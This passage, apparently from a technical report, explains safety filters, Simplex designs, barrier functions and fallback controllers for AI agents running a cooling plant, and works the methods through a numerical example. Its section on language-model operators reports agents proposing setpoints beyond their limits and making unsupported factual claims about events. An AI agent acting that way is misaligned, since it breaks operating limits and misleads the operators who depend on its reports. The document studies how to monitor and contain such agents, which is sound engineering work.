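A plant can be within all its safety limits but already certain to break one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can't stop it in time. A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the plant within every safety limit from then on, and the recoverable set contains all such states.

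The set of recoverable states depends on the fallback as well as the plant. In the example loop, a fallback that supplied only 900 kW would have no recoverable states, because the water would keep warming until it passed 10 °C. A fallback's recoverable set can be no larger than the largest set that any controller could achieve, which control engineers call the viability kernel.

Suppose the example loop is running at 1,000 kW and the agent proposes a cut to u kW. The cut takes effect immediately. The filter can't act again for five minutes, and any extra cooling it orders then arrives ten minutes later. The loop therefore runs at u kW for a quarter of an hour and warms by

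(1,000 − u) ÷ 50 × 0.25 = (1,000 − u) ÷ 200 °C.

If the water is now at temperature T, it stays at or below 10 °C only if T + (1,000 − u) ÷ 200 ≤ 10, which rearranges to

u ≥ 1,000 − 200 × (10 − T).

A cut to 800 kW warms the water by 1 °C, so the filter can accept it only at or below 9.0 °C. At 9.4 °C, the filter must require at least 1,000 − 200 × 0.6 = 880 kW. This minimum is less strict than the simple rule, which forbids requests below 1,000 kW when the water is above 9 °C, but it protects the loop equally well.

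Whether the loop can recover depends on its cooling output as well as its temperature. At 9.4 °C, there is no danger with 1,000 kW of cooling running. With 800 kW, the water will warm by 0.67 °C before any new order takes effect, so it will pass 10 °C whatever the filter does. The filter must therefore track the present cooling output and any orders that have not yet taken effect. The formula above covers only cuts, because an order to increase cooling leaves the old output in place for ten minutes.

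### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a control design that builds a filter around the recoverable set. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes its three parts. A complex controller, which here would be the agent, runs the plant but may contain errors. A verified safety controller is the backup. A decision module, also verified, chooses which controller's command reaches the equipment.

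One switching rule they describe looks one interval ahead. The decision module calculates what would happen if the agent's command ran for a single interval and the backup then took over. If the plant would break a limit before or after the handover, the backup takes over immediately. A plant that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays recoverable, because the module passes only commands after which the backup could still keep the plant within its limits. The 880 kW calculation applies this rule to the cooling loop. At 9.4 °C, a Simplex system would refuse 820 kW and give control to the backup, whereas a projecting filter would raise the command to 880 kW.

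Checking only that the next state is within limits isn't enough, because physical systems have inertia. By the time a bad state is one step away, it may be too late to avoid it, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*.

Engineers can also work out the recoverable set in advance. For linear plants, Abdi and colleagues describe a method that produces a backup controller and an ellipsoid of states from which that controller can recover the plant. The module then only has to test whether the current state lies inside the ellipsoid, which takes almost no time. If the plant is not linear, an ellipsoid fits the true set badly, and the module will switch to the backup earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich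 and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does the heavy calculations at design time and assembles a region to suit current conditions during operation. On a mobile robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst.

#### The black-box variant

Ordinary Simplex needs a backup controller that someone has proved safe, and for nonlinear plants there is no direct way to build one. Mehmood and colleagues drop that requirement. Their decision module checks a complete plan each time and stores the last plan that passed. With the example loop at 9.4 °C and 1,000 kW, it would work as follows:

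1. The agent proposes 880 kW.
2. The backup controller extends this into a sequence, such as 880 kW now and 1,000 kW from the next decision onwards.
3. The decision module simulates the sequence. The water rises to 10.0 °C and stays there, so the module accepts the sequence and stores it.
4. The plant receives the first command.
5. Five minutes later the water is at 9.6 °C and the agent proposes 880 kW again. Delaying the increase by another five minutes would take the water to 10.2 °C, so the module rejects the new sequence and sends the next stored command, 1,000 kW.

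Mehmood and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe whatever the agent and the backup do, provided the module starts with a command sequence that keeps the plant safe forever and then accepts only such sequences. The backup can therefore be a neural network too. A module that rejected every proposal would meet these conditions, so they also prove that the agent keeps full control if each of its commands leaves a safe sequence available, the backup always finds one, and the module always recognises it as safe.

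In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 F-16s across a circle. Without supervision, two of the aircraft collided. With the decision module in place, every aircraft crossed and kept at least 1,500 feet from the others.

The "safe forever" condition is hard for a cooling plant to meet. A drone can land and stay landed, and an aircraft can circle, but the example loop can hold at 1,000 kW only because its heat load never changes. In a real building, a fixed command will eventually supply too much or too little cooling because the heat load varies, so the stored plan would have to end with a working controller instead of a constant.

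### Control barrier functions

Simplex leaves the agent in full control until the last moment when the plant can still be recovered, then takes control away. A control barrier function allows a filter to intervene more gradually. The function assigns each plant state x a number h(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the filter limits how quickly h(x) may fall.

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the condition in two forms. For a controller that acts continuously, it is

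dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that equals zero at h = 0 and rises from there. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all. For a controller that acts at intervals, the condition is

h(next) ≥ β(h(now)),

where β is a function of the same type. The filter uses a model of the plant to predict the next state for each possible command u, and sends the command that minimises ‖u − u_agent‖² among those that meet the condition. This is projection again, with a permitted region that the filter recalculates at every decision.

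The guarantee mainly assumes that the model is accurate and that, from every state that h defines as safe, at least one available command satisfies the condition. Wang and colleagues describe building the controller as straightforward once a valid h exists, but finding one is much harder, and no formula works for every plant.

The cooling loop shows that the second assumption can easily fail. An obvious choice is h = 10 − T, the number of degrees left before the limit, with the rule h(next) ≥ 0.5 h(now). This lets the loop use at most half of its remaining margin in one decision. At 9.4 °C the margin is 0.6 °C, so the water must be no warmer than 9.7 °C five minutes later. A command of 820 kW warms the loop by 180 ÷ 50 = 3.6 °C an hour, or 0.3 °C in five minutes, so it just passes.

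After five minutes the water is at 9.7 °C, as predicted. Even if the filter now commands full cooling, the loop stays at 820 kW for another ten minutes and warms by a further 0.6 °C, to 10.3 °C.

The rule failed because 10 − T isn't a valid barrier function for this plant. At 9.7 °C with 820 kW running, its value is 0.3, which counts as safe, but no command can keep the water below the limit. The function would be valid if extra cooling took effect immediately, because 1,000 kW would then always hold the temperature. The model must include the actuator delay, and h must account for the warming that the filter can no longer prevent.

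A better h is 10 minus the highest temperature the loop would reach if the filter ordered full cooling immediately. With c kW running (1,000 or less) and no orders on their way, that is

h = 10 − T − (1,000 − c) ÷ 300.

At 9.4 °C and 1,000 kW, h is still 0.6. Five minutes after a cut to 820 kW, h would be 10 − 9.7 − 0.6 = −0.3, which matches the overshoot, so the filter rejects the cut. The lowest command that satisfies the halving rule is now 940 kW. A cut to 880 kW would bring h to exactly zero, which is recoverable but uses up the whole margin in one decision. The extra 60 kW of cooling slows the approach to the limit.

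Even with a valid barrier function, a safety filter can satisfy its own constraint while making another part of the system's state grow without bound. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) give examples in *When are safety filters safe?* where that part would have stayed bounded without the filter. In a chiller plant, the equivalent might be a filter that keeps the chilled water cold by pushing ever more heat into a condenser loop whose temperature it doesn't check. Choi and colleagues want designers to check the stability of the rest of the system as well as the constraint, which seems sensible for any plant where the filter uses only a few of many measurements.

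### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead and needs no ready-made h for the whole plant. At each decision it looks for a sequence of commands u₀, u₁, and so on that starts as close as possible to the agent's proposal and keeps the plant safe. In a simplified version of the problem in Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, the filter minimises

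‖u₀ − u_agent‖

subject to these conditions:

- x₀ is the plant's current state;
- each later state follows from the model, xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ);
- every command and every predicted state is within its limits;
- the final state x_N lies in a terminal set, from which a known method can keep the plant safe indefinitely.

The plant receives only u₀, and the filter solves the problem again at the next decision. Simplex tests one backup plan, but this filter can search over every plan the equipment could carry out, so it may allow an action that Simplex would reject.

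For the example loop, a suitable terminal set is a temperature at or below 10 °C with at least 1,000 kW running. Suppose the filter predicts three steps (15 minutes) ahead, and the agent proposes 820 kW when the loop is at 9.4 °C. Every plan that begins with 820 kW ends at 10.3 °C, above the 10 °C limit, so the filter raises the command to 880 kW. The predicted temperatures are then 9.6, 9.8 and 10.0 °C.

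The horizon and the terminal set have to suit the delay. With a two-step horizon and no terminal set, the filter would predict 9.7 and 10.0 °C for 820 kW and let it pass. Adding the terminal set would make the filter block every cut, because no order to restore cooling could arrive within ten minutes.

This method takes a lot of computation, and the planning problem may have no solution. Didier and Zeilinger note that hard limits often leave a predictive controller without a feasible plan, because the model omits something or a sensor is noisy. Designers commonly let the plan break a limit slightly, but the proof then generally no longer holds once the plant is outside its limits. An earlier method solved two planning problems at every step to restore a guarantee of recovery. Didier and Zeilinger replace most of that computation with a learned approximation that looks only one step ahead.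 They tested it in simulation on a linear system and on miniature race cars.

### Faults in the filter itself

#### Model error

Every filter that protects a measurement relies on a model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the filter's guarantee is invalid if the real system differs significantly from that model. Suppose the heat load in the example loop is 1,100 kW but the filter assumes 1,000. At 9.4 °C the filter passes a cut in cooling to 880 kW, and over the next 15 minutes the water warms by 220 ÷ 50 × 0.25 = 1.1 °C, to 10.5 °C. An error in the delay has a similar effect. If the load is 1,000 kW as assumed but extra cooling takes 15 minutes to arrive instead of ten, the water reaches 10.2 °C after the same cut.

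The usual remedy is to design for the worst case within stated bounds. If the load can reach 1,100 kW, the filter should require at least 980 kW at 9.4 °C. That uses up to 100 kW of extra cooling on days when the load is only 1,000 kW, and the filter still fails if the load exceeds the bound. An error in the temperature reading would make the filter's calculation wrong in the same way.

#### Repeated switching

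Suppose the water in the example loop starts at 9.0 °C, an agent requests 800 kW at every decision, and a Simplex filter has a 1,200 kW backup. The filter accepts the first request. Five minutes later it refuses the second and switches to full cooling, which arrives after 15 minutes, when the water is at 10.0 °C. The water then cools for 15 minutes to 9.0 °C, and the filter accepts the agent's request again. The plant swings between 800 and 1,200 kW every half-hour. This saves no cooling, because the average output must still equal the heat load.

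A projecting filter handles the same agent better. After the first cut, it sends the closest safe command, 1,000 kW, and the loop settles at 10.0 °C and stays there, right on its limit. Similarly, Wang and colleagues associate erratic switching with filters that swap controllers and describe barrier-function filters as smooth. But Jäger and colleagues list rapid switching and actuator wear among the drawbacks of barrier-function filters, because small fluctuations near the safety limit turn the constraint on and off. Both can be right, since a filter that is smooth with perfect measurements may still jitter when the readings are noisy.

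One way to stop the cycle is to latch the switch, so that the backup stays in control until the plant meets a separate release condition. Another is to blend the two controllers' commands and shift the weighting gradually as the plant nears its limit. Jäger and colleagues consider blending hard to prove safe because the two commands can cancel each other out.

#### Late answers

A filter that solves an optimisation problem may not finish in time. Jäger and colleagues note that a maximum solving time is difficult to guarantee for many nonlinear systems. A plant with five minutes between decisions has much more time than a robot, which has fractions of a second, but it still needs a rule for what to do if the solver crashes or never finishes.

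In Black-box Simplex, if the agent, the backup or the check exceeds its time limit, the decision module abandons the calculation and sends the next command from the stored sequence, which it has already checked. The module can accept the agent's commands again once the checks finish on time.

#### Hardware shared with the agent

A filter on the same computer as the agent can fail when the agent does. Abdi and colleagues point out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash stops the safety controller or the decision module, nothing protects the plant. Mehmood and colleagues suggest putting the unverified controllers on dedicated hardware. Google's data centres already had this separation, because the agent ran in the cloud and the local control system made its own check.

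Abdi and colleagues designed a safeguard for equipment with only one processor. In each cycle, the safety controller runs first and queues its command for the actuators. The complex controller runs next, and the decision module replaces the queued command only if the newer one is safe. If the complex controller hangs, the safe command stays in place. A hardware timer called a watchdog restarts the whole computer if a critical task doesn't finish on time, and the software reloads from read-only memory. The design works only if the restart is quick enough not to disrupt the plant. It also assumes that faults can stop the safety software from producing output but can't corrupt that output, and that sensor readings stay correct.

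### Training an agent with the filter in place

An agent trained without its filter may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects during operation, as in the half-hour cycle above. Training the agent with the filter in place lets it learn what its proposals lead to. Many researchers expected such training to limit how well an agent could perform.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce an agent's long-run performance, provided the filter is perfect. A perfect filter keeps the system inside the largest set of states that any controller could keep safe, and it changes an action only if that action would take the system outside the set. Under such a filter, training never causes a violation, and learning methods that normally converge still do. The best agent trained this way, run through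 the same filter, scores as well in the long run as the best possible safe controller. Intuitively, this is because the filter blocks only unsafe actions, so every safe strategy remains available to the agent.

The proof assumes that every training run starts in a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the system nor the filter changes over time. A chiller plant fits the last assumption poorly, since heat exchangers foul and engineers replace pumps. A perfect filter is also hard to compute. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact calculation does not scale beyond six continuous variables, and BCOOLER read 50 measurements. The theorem's assurance does not cover a filter that is too strict. For example, an agent trained under the rule "never below 1,000 kW above 9 °C" could never learn to use the 880 kW that is safe at 9.4 °C.

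Oh and colleagues also tested approximate filters on a simulated robot car, with two tasks and five training runs for each method. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback to check whether the car could reach a safe stop, and it allowed no violations. Another used a learned safety score and allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two methods that trained without a filter. Agents trained with either filter performed at least as well as those trained without one. The first filter's result owes much to the car being safe when stationary, and a cooling plant under load has no equivalent safe state.

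An agent trained with a filter has no reason to learn which of its requests are safe. If the filter changes requests for 800 and 820 kW to 880 kW, the agent gets the same result as if it had requested 880. The filter then becomes part of the controller, and the agent's good behaviour doesn't justify removing or loosening it later. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires the same filter in training and operation. It also notes that its result for a single agent doesn't carry over directly to robots competing with each other, because each robot's safety depends on what the others do. Two agents controlling linked equipment on one site would at least raise the same question.

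### Language models as plant operators

Some researchers now use large language models as the agent. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes them as useful for judgements that are hard to list in advance, such as whether to reduce production during a fault instead of demanding more cooling. It advises against them where rules already cover the problem or the plant needs a response within milliseconds.

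Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, gave each control loop in a dairy barn's ventilation system its own language-model operator, responsible for one measured quantity. An "orchestrator" combined the operators' outputs. It was a fixed chain of rules in one version and a second language model in another. The operators were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that ran offline on a consumer graphics card. Every five minutes they made a decision and wrote a reason for it, which could go into the plant's logbook. The test covered four days of "mixed-season" conditions. The barn was almost certainly simulated, since a real barn wouldn't pass through several seasons in four days, but the abstract doesn't say so outright.

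The fixed orchestrator uses selectors, which are standard components in process control. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) explains them with the example of a cow barn, where one fan must keep carbon dioxide at or below 1,000 parts per million and the temperature between 5 and 20 °C. A MAX selector passes on the higher of two fan speeds, and a MIN selector passes on the lower. On a cold night, the fan might have to run at 40 percent to meet the carbon dioxide limit, but at 20 percent or less to keep the barn above 5 °C. The MAX selector comes last in the chain because carbon dioxide has priority, so the fan runs at 40 percent and the temperature falls below 5 °C.

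Nogueira and Skogestad state that this resolves every conflict between constraints in a fixed way, whatever the language models produce. That makes the system predictable, but it guarantees less than a recoverable-state check does. If the carbon dioxide operator requests a speed of 10 percent when the cows need 40 percent, there may be no conflict, and the selectors will pass on a speed that is too low. A filter that predicted the carbon dioxide level could catch the mistake.

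Fixed rules look like a better check than a second language model. *OperAItor* (2026) compares several kinds of check in a simulated acetone plant where agents respond to faults. With the small model Llama 3.2 3B as the agent, the plant stopped 13 times without any check, 7 times with fixed rules and 15 times with a language model as judge. The difference between 13 and 15 could be chance, but there is no sign that the judge helped. In four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, no single action the study evaluated could have saved the plant, so no filter could have found a good correction.

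*Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports live runs in which language-model agents could change an air-conditioning system's setpoints only through a safety layer. The layer received 61 commands in 14 runs and rejected 25 of them. Fifteen were for a setpoint that was off limits for that run, nine exceeded a limit on cumulative change, and one was too large a step. Eleven of the rejected commands had some justification, because they were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation advises adjusting together with another one. The agents brought the controlled quantity into its target band in 12 of the 14 runs.

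Their descriptions of events were less reliable. In each run, 24 to 68 percent of one model's factual claims had no support in the evidence it had at the time, compared with 4 to 19 percent for another model. A filter should therefore take the plant's state from the instruments, not from the agent's account.

Checking one proposal at a time can also miss a harmful sequence until it is well under way. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) found, on a standard model of a distillation column, that such a sequence could begin with proposals that each looked acceptable, and the filter stepped in only towards the end. In one set of tests, 534 of the filter's 590 interventions were at a safety limit. In some cases the agent had in effect given up on the product specification, and the filter kept the column within its limits but could not bring the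 product back to specification.

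## Which value or controller takes over when the agent's action is not used

Suppose the water in the example loop is at 9.0 °C, the agent cuts cooling to 800 kW, and its program then crashes. A safety filter would have accepted that cut, because there is just enough time to reverse it. The water now warms by 4 °C an hour and will reach the 10 °C limit in 15 minutes. At the next check, five minutes after the cut, the water is at 9.33 °C and no new command has arrived. If the plant calls for more cooling then, the extra output arrives ten minutes later, just as the water reaches the limit.

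Engineers can choose among eight kinds of fallback for that moment. The results below assume that the heat load stays at 1,000 kW.

| Fallback | What it needs | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last accepted value | the last command | passes 10 °C after 15 minutes |
| Stored setpoint of 1,200 kW | one number | peaks at 10.0 °C, then cools by 4 °C an hour |
| Setpoint table indexed by heat load | the table and a load reading | with an entry of 1,050 kW, peaks at 10.0 °C, then cools by 1 °C an hour |
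| Incumbent controller | its rules and working sensors | depends on the rules; one that adds cooling slowly peaks at 10.5 °C |
| Precomputed trajectory | a checked sequence of commands | peaks at 10.0 °C, then settles at 8.0 °C |
| Action with the least predicted risk | live readings and a working risk model | peaks at 10.0 °C if the model looks far enough ahead |
| Operator | an alarm, a display and a trained person | each minute of delay adds 0.07 °C to the peak |
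| Shutdown | the right order for stopping equipment | stopping the machines works; stopping only the chillers passes 10 °C in two minutes |

A peak of exactly 10.0 °C leaves no margin. If the safety system trips at 9.8 °C, it will shut down the machines before the extra cooling arrives. The filter on such a plant should therefore allow a cut to 800 kW only at or below 8.8 °C.

### Holding the last value

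Holding the last command takes no calculation and causes no sudden change. How long it stays safe depends on that command and on the heat load. If cooling is held at 1,000 kW and the load rises by 100 kW, the water warms by 2 °C an hour and goes from 9.0 °C to the 10.0 °C limit in half an hour. In a plant that changes slowly, holding is a sensible way to get through one missed decision.

If holding the last command is the only fallback, the engineer has to limit the agent to commands the loop can sustain. The loop can't sustain any command below 1,000 kW, so the filter should reject all of them.

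Some plants hold the last value even though nobody chose that behavior. In BACnet, a common communications standard for building equipment, a command normally stays in force until the sender withdraws it or a higher-priority command overrides it. An agent that crashes doesn't withdraw its last command, so the equipment may keep following that command and never use the fallback setpoint stored in its memory.

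### Stored setpoints

Trane's *Symbio 800 Integration Points List* (2024) gives 44 °F (6.7 °C) as the "relinquish default" for the chilled-water setpoint on one chiller model. This value applies when no system is commanding the setpoint. Trane lists the same default for a second model, so it looks like a general factory value, which an engineer still has to check against the needs of a particular building.

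Some chillers also detect lost communication themselves. Trane specifies that another model stops using the external setpoint after 35 to 40 seconds without communication and takes one from the next source in its order of priority. Whoever installs an agent on such a chiller needs to know what setpoint that source contains.

A stored temperature can suit more conditions than a stored output in kilowatts, because the chiller's own controller raises or lowers the output to hold that temperature as the load changes. It still fails if the load exceeds the chiller's capacity or if the chiller's thermometer is wrong.

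The second fault is common enough to plan for. Luo and colleagues describe chillers whose own thermometers read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the upper limit was 45 °F. A chiller set to 45 °F delivered water that measured 43 °F in the main pipe. BCOOLER learned to use a setpoint of 47 °F, which gave 45 °F. With the same error, a stored value of 44 °F would give 42 °F, colder than necessary but within the limit. If the chiller's thermometer read 2 °F low, the stored value would give 46 °F and exceed the limit.

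Copying the fallback from the agent's recent choices would be risky for the same reason. A stored value of 47 °F would work until a technician recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, but would then put the supply 2 °F over its limit.

### Fixed values and values that depend on conditions

In the example loop, where the setpoint is the cooling output, a single stored value suits only some heat loads. The table shows how fast the water warms (+) or cools (−) once the stored output takes effect.

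| Heat load | At 1,050 kW | At 1,200 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 900 kW | −3 °C an hour | −6 °C an hour |
| 1,000 kW | −1 °C an hour | −4 °C an hour |
| 1,100 kW | +1 °C an hour | −2 °C an hour |
| 1,300 kW | +5 °C an hour | +2 °C an hour |

A stored cooling setpoint of 1,050 kW is enough for the normal heat load, but at a load of 1,100 kW the water warms by a degree every hour. A stored setpoint of 1,200 kW covers both loads. No cooling setpoint is enough for a heat load of 1,300 kW. Even with the chillers already at full output, the water warms from 9.0 °C to the limit in half an hour, and the machines have to give off at least 100 kW less heat to hold the temperature steady.

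The outcome is much worse if the agent cuts cooling to 800 kW and then crashes while the load is 1,300 kW. The water warms by 10 °C an hour and reaches the limit after six minutes, one minute after the check that finds no command. The only remedy is to reduce the heat load by 500 kW within that minute and keep it down until the extra cooling arrives. A filter that used the actual load would have rejected the cut.

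An engineer can store a table instead of one number. For instance, the table could divide the load into bands of 100 kW and set the cooling 50 kW above the top of each band. Cooling would then be 1,050 kW for loads between 900 and 1,000 kW, and 1,150 kW for loads between 1,000 and 1,100 kW, so the loop would cool by 1 to 3 °C an hour. The scheme stops working above a load of 1,150 kW, because the chillers can't provide the extra 50 kW.

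A table of fallback setpoints works only if the reading used to select the row is correct. If the load meter is stuck at 950 kW while the true load is 1,100 kW, the plant will apply 1,050 kW of cooling and warm up. The table should therefore specify which row to use when the reading is missing or implausible, usually the one for the highest load.

Some settings have no good fixed value. The number of mechanical chillers, for example, has to depend on the operating mode, since zero is right only in free cooling. The right number also varies with the load. In data from one of the buildings, Luo and colleagues found that two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons (roughly 700 kW) but less than one at 800 tons. A fallback that always runs two chillers would waste some energy at night, but this is acceptable because the plant rarely uses the fallback.

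Stored values also go out of date. Dirt, mineral scale and corrosion reduce a chiller's capacity over months or years, and cleaning immediately restores its efficiency. If fouling has lowered the example loop's maximum cooling capacity from 1,200 to 1,080 kW, the fallback that previously cooled the water at a load of 1,100 kW now lets it warm by 0.4 °C an hour.

### Which direction is conservative

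Engineers often call a fallback conservative without saying which hazard it guards against. Ordering 1,200 kW of cooling protects the servers from overheating, but it can freeze the water if nobody attends to the loop. At a load of 1,000 kW, water that peaked at 10.0 °C falls to 4 °C after 90 minutes and to its freezing point after two and a half hours. If most of the machines are idle and the load is only 600 kW, the water cools by 12 °C an hour and reaches freezing from 9 °C in 45 minutes. Ice can burst a pipe or a heat exchanger, and a burst pipe stops the cooling.

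Condensation can begin long before that. Air at 24 °C and 50 percent humidity leaves water on any surface colder than about 13 °C. Chilled-water pipes have insulation for this reason, but insulation thick enough for water at 9 °C may be too thin at 4 °C, and dripping water can damage electronics.

A controller can accept setpoints that are unsafe. The first Trane chiller's chilled-water setpoint can be anywhere from 0 to 86 °F, depending on the installed options, even though plain water freezes at 32 °F. The other defaults in the same list each prioritise some aims over others. For example, the default limit on the chiller's electric current is 100 percent of its rated load, which allows maximum cooling. That suits a building that must stay cold, but would be wrong for a site running on a small backup generator.

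So the fallback needs both an upper and a lower limit, and usually a condition that ends it. For the example loop, "1,200 kW until the water reaches 8 °C, then match the load" is much safer to leave unattended than a constant 1,200 kW.

### Processes that can stop and processes that must keep running

Switching everything off is often the safest fallback for a conveyor belt, but not for every process. An engineer can check whether a process can safely stop by asking what would happen to each limited quantity if every actuator lost power and nobody came for a day. A tank with its inlet valve closed would stay as it was, while the example loop at full load would warm by 20 °C an hour.

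Even where a stopped state is safe, the system may need active control to reach it. Mehmood and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that has to steer to the side of the road before it stops. For fixed-wing aircraft, which can only circle, the fallback is meant to give people time to intervene.

A cooling plant falls in between, because it can stop once its heat source has. If the operators stop the chillers first, the water warms past 10 °C within minutes. If they stop the machines but forget to stop the chillers, 800 kW of cooling continues with no heat load, and the water cools by 16 °C an hour, going from 9.33 °C to freezing in 35 minutes. A written shutdown procedure for this plant would have the operators stop the machines and then the chillers, and would allow for machines that need several minutes to save their work.

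If a process has to keep running, its last fallback must be a controller or a person able to respond to changes for as long as the agent's actions are not used. A fixed command is suitable only until one of them takes over.

### Precomputed trajectories

A trajectory is a sequence of commands checked in advance. For the example loop, it could be 1,200 kW for half an hour and then 1,000 kW. If the plant starts it at the first check after the crash, the water peaks at 10.0 °C, cools to 8.0 °C and stays there. Staying at 1,200 kW permanently would slowly cool the water towards freezing.

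In Black-box Simplex, the last command of a stored sequence must be safe to repeat forever. Mehmood and colleagues mention that a sequence could instead end by repeating a pattern of several commands, but they don't develop the idea. A building's heat load roughly follows a daily and weekly cycle, so a daily pattern of cooling might fit it well.

Nothing corrects such a sequence while it runs. If the final command falls short of the load by 1 percent (10 kW), the loop warms by 0.2 °C an hour, or one degree in five hours. That drift would be acceptable for an evening, but a weekend would need a controller that responds to the measured temperature. A sequence is also valid only for the starting state it was made for. The one above assumes a cut at 9.0 °C and would break the limit if the cut came at 9.5 °C.

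### The action with the least predicted risk

The rule from Liu and colleagues takes the least risky action when none is below the risk threshold. It needs a running program and a trained model, so it cannot help when the agent's computer has crashed. They claim only that the rule keeps the controller well-defined when every option looks risky, so the least risky action may still be unsafe.

The risk model estimates the danger over a short period ahead, and the length of that period is critical in a plant with delays. Suppose the loop is running at 800 kW and the model covers the next ten minutes. A command for more cooling has no effect in that time, so the predicted risk is the same for 800 kW and 1,200 kW, and the rule has no basis for choosing between them. If the model covers 20 minutes, the predicted risks differ.

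### Handing over to an operator

An operator can use information that no sensor provides, such as the sound of a failing pump, and can assess a situation that no one planned for, but people react slowly. In the example, the operator would have to order more cooling at the same check that reveals the crash, which leaves no time to read the alarm.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, written jointly by nine government agencies, warns that when an AI system directly controls equipment, trouble can escalate before operators notice it. It also warns that operators who rely heavily on the AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A reliable agent makes this worse, because an operator who takes over once a year gets little practice. CISA recommends writing standard procedures for intervening and training staff to check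 the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor.

An operator is therefore a good second fallback. The first should be automatic and keep the plant safe long enough for a person to arrive, understand what has happened and act. With the chillers at 1,200 kW and a load of 1,000 kW, the loop gives that person well over an hour.

### Testing the assumption that the incumbent is safe

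For many plants, the obvious fallback is the controller that ran them before the agent. It adapts to changing loads, the staff know it, and it may have years of good results. However, those results come from plant states that the controller itself produced, and the agent may leave the plant in a different state.

Suppose the example loop's incumbent controller has always kept the water between 6 and 8 °C, never cuts cooling below 950 kW, and responds to warm water by adding 50 kW every five minutes. At 8 °C with 950 kW of cooling, the water warms by only 1 °C an hour, so these steps are fast enough. The controller could have run for 20 years without breaking the limit.

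Now it takes over from the crashed agent at 9.33 °C, with 800 kW running:

1. It orders 850 kW, which arrives ten minutes later, when the water is at 10.0 °C.
2. Its next three orders raise the cooling to 900, 950 and 1,000 kW at five-minute intervals.
3. Meanwhile the water warms by another 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08 °C, and peaks at 10.5 °C.

There are at least two ways to fix this. The plant can order 1,200 kW first and give the incumbent control only once the water is back at 8 °C. Or the filter can keep the plant in states from which this incumbent can recover, by allowing a cut to 800 kW only when the water is at or below 8.5 °C. The second option takes away some of the agent's freedom but needs no extra fallback.

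Real agents take plants to unfamiliar states. Gamble and Gao quote a Google operator who was amazed that the AI used winter conditions to make "colder than normal water". Colder water is unlikely to harm a server, but rules written for normal temperatures might respond to it in a way nobody has seen, such as switching chillers off. At the BCOOLER sites, the incumbent used a fixed target for the condenser water, while the agent chose lower targets on average. The agent could also leave the incumbent with too few chillers. If the agent has just stopped one, and the two-hour minimum between switches also applies to the incumbent, the incumbent may have to meet a rising load with the chillers still running.

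The BCOOLER trials offer some evidence that the incumbent controller can safely take over from the agent. The two took turns running each site, usually a day at a time, for three months, so the incumbent took over dozens of times. Luo and colleagues report no harm from these handovers. But they excluded the two hours after each handover from their analysis, because one controller's effects carried over into the other's results. This was reasonable for comparing energy use, but it left out the hours that would show how well the incumbent controls a plant the agent has just been running.

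The incumbent controller in the trials was in unusually good condition. Engineers had tuned it for the trials, and it stayed in regular use because it alternated days with the agent. On a plant where an agent has run for two years, pumps and limits may have changed without anyone updating the old rules. Even in the trials, the incumbent may not have been fully safe, since it also broke some of the limits written for the agent.

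### Guarantees inherited from a trusted fallback

Several recent methods combine an agent with an already trusted fallback policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Each method comes with a proof that the combination keeps one of the fallback policy's good properties, but the property differs between methods.

#### Reaching a goal

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) concerns eventually reaching a target region and staying there. Its program, CALF-Wrapper, chooses between the agent and the fallback at every step. It uses the agent's critic, a neural network that estimates how much reward the agent will collect from the current state onward.

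The agent acts if the critic's estimate exceeds the best value recorded so far by at least a fixed amount. Otherwise the fallback acts, unless the agent is selected at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. By default, the fallback always acts inside the target region.

The proof depends on the agent getting only a finite number of turns. If the estimate starts at −100, cannot exceed 0, and must rise by at least 5 each time, the agent gets at most 20 turns that way. If the probability of a random turn starts at 0.5 and falls by 10 percent at each step, the expected number of random turns is at most 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. After the agent's last turn, the fallback runs alone. The fallback reaches the target from any state, so the combination does too. If the fallback succeeds with a probability of at least 95 percent, so does the combination.

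This depends heavily on the phrase "from any state". The slow incumbent in the cooling example may well satisfy it, because it eventually brings the water back to 8 °C, but the water passes 10.5 °C on the way. Malaniya and colleagues say clearly that their method doesn't detect or prevent breaches of a limit. Their basic theorem gives no deadline for reaching the target. A second theorem bounds the expected distance from the target and the time taken, but it needs a stronger assumption about how quickly the fallback progresses.

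The method suits tasks with an end, such as bringing a plant up to temperature. Normal operation of a chiller plant has no end, so the wrapper would eventually stop using the agent, and the energy savings would stop too. The method was tested only in simulation, on tasks such as swinging up a pendulum and steering an underwater vehicle around contaminated water, and there the combination reached the target as often as was possible.

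#### Costing little more than the fallback

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, compare the agent with the fallback throughout its operation. Their guarantee is

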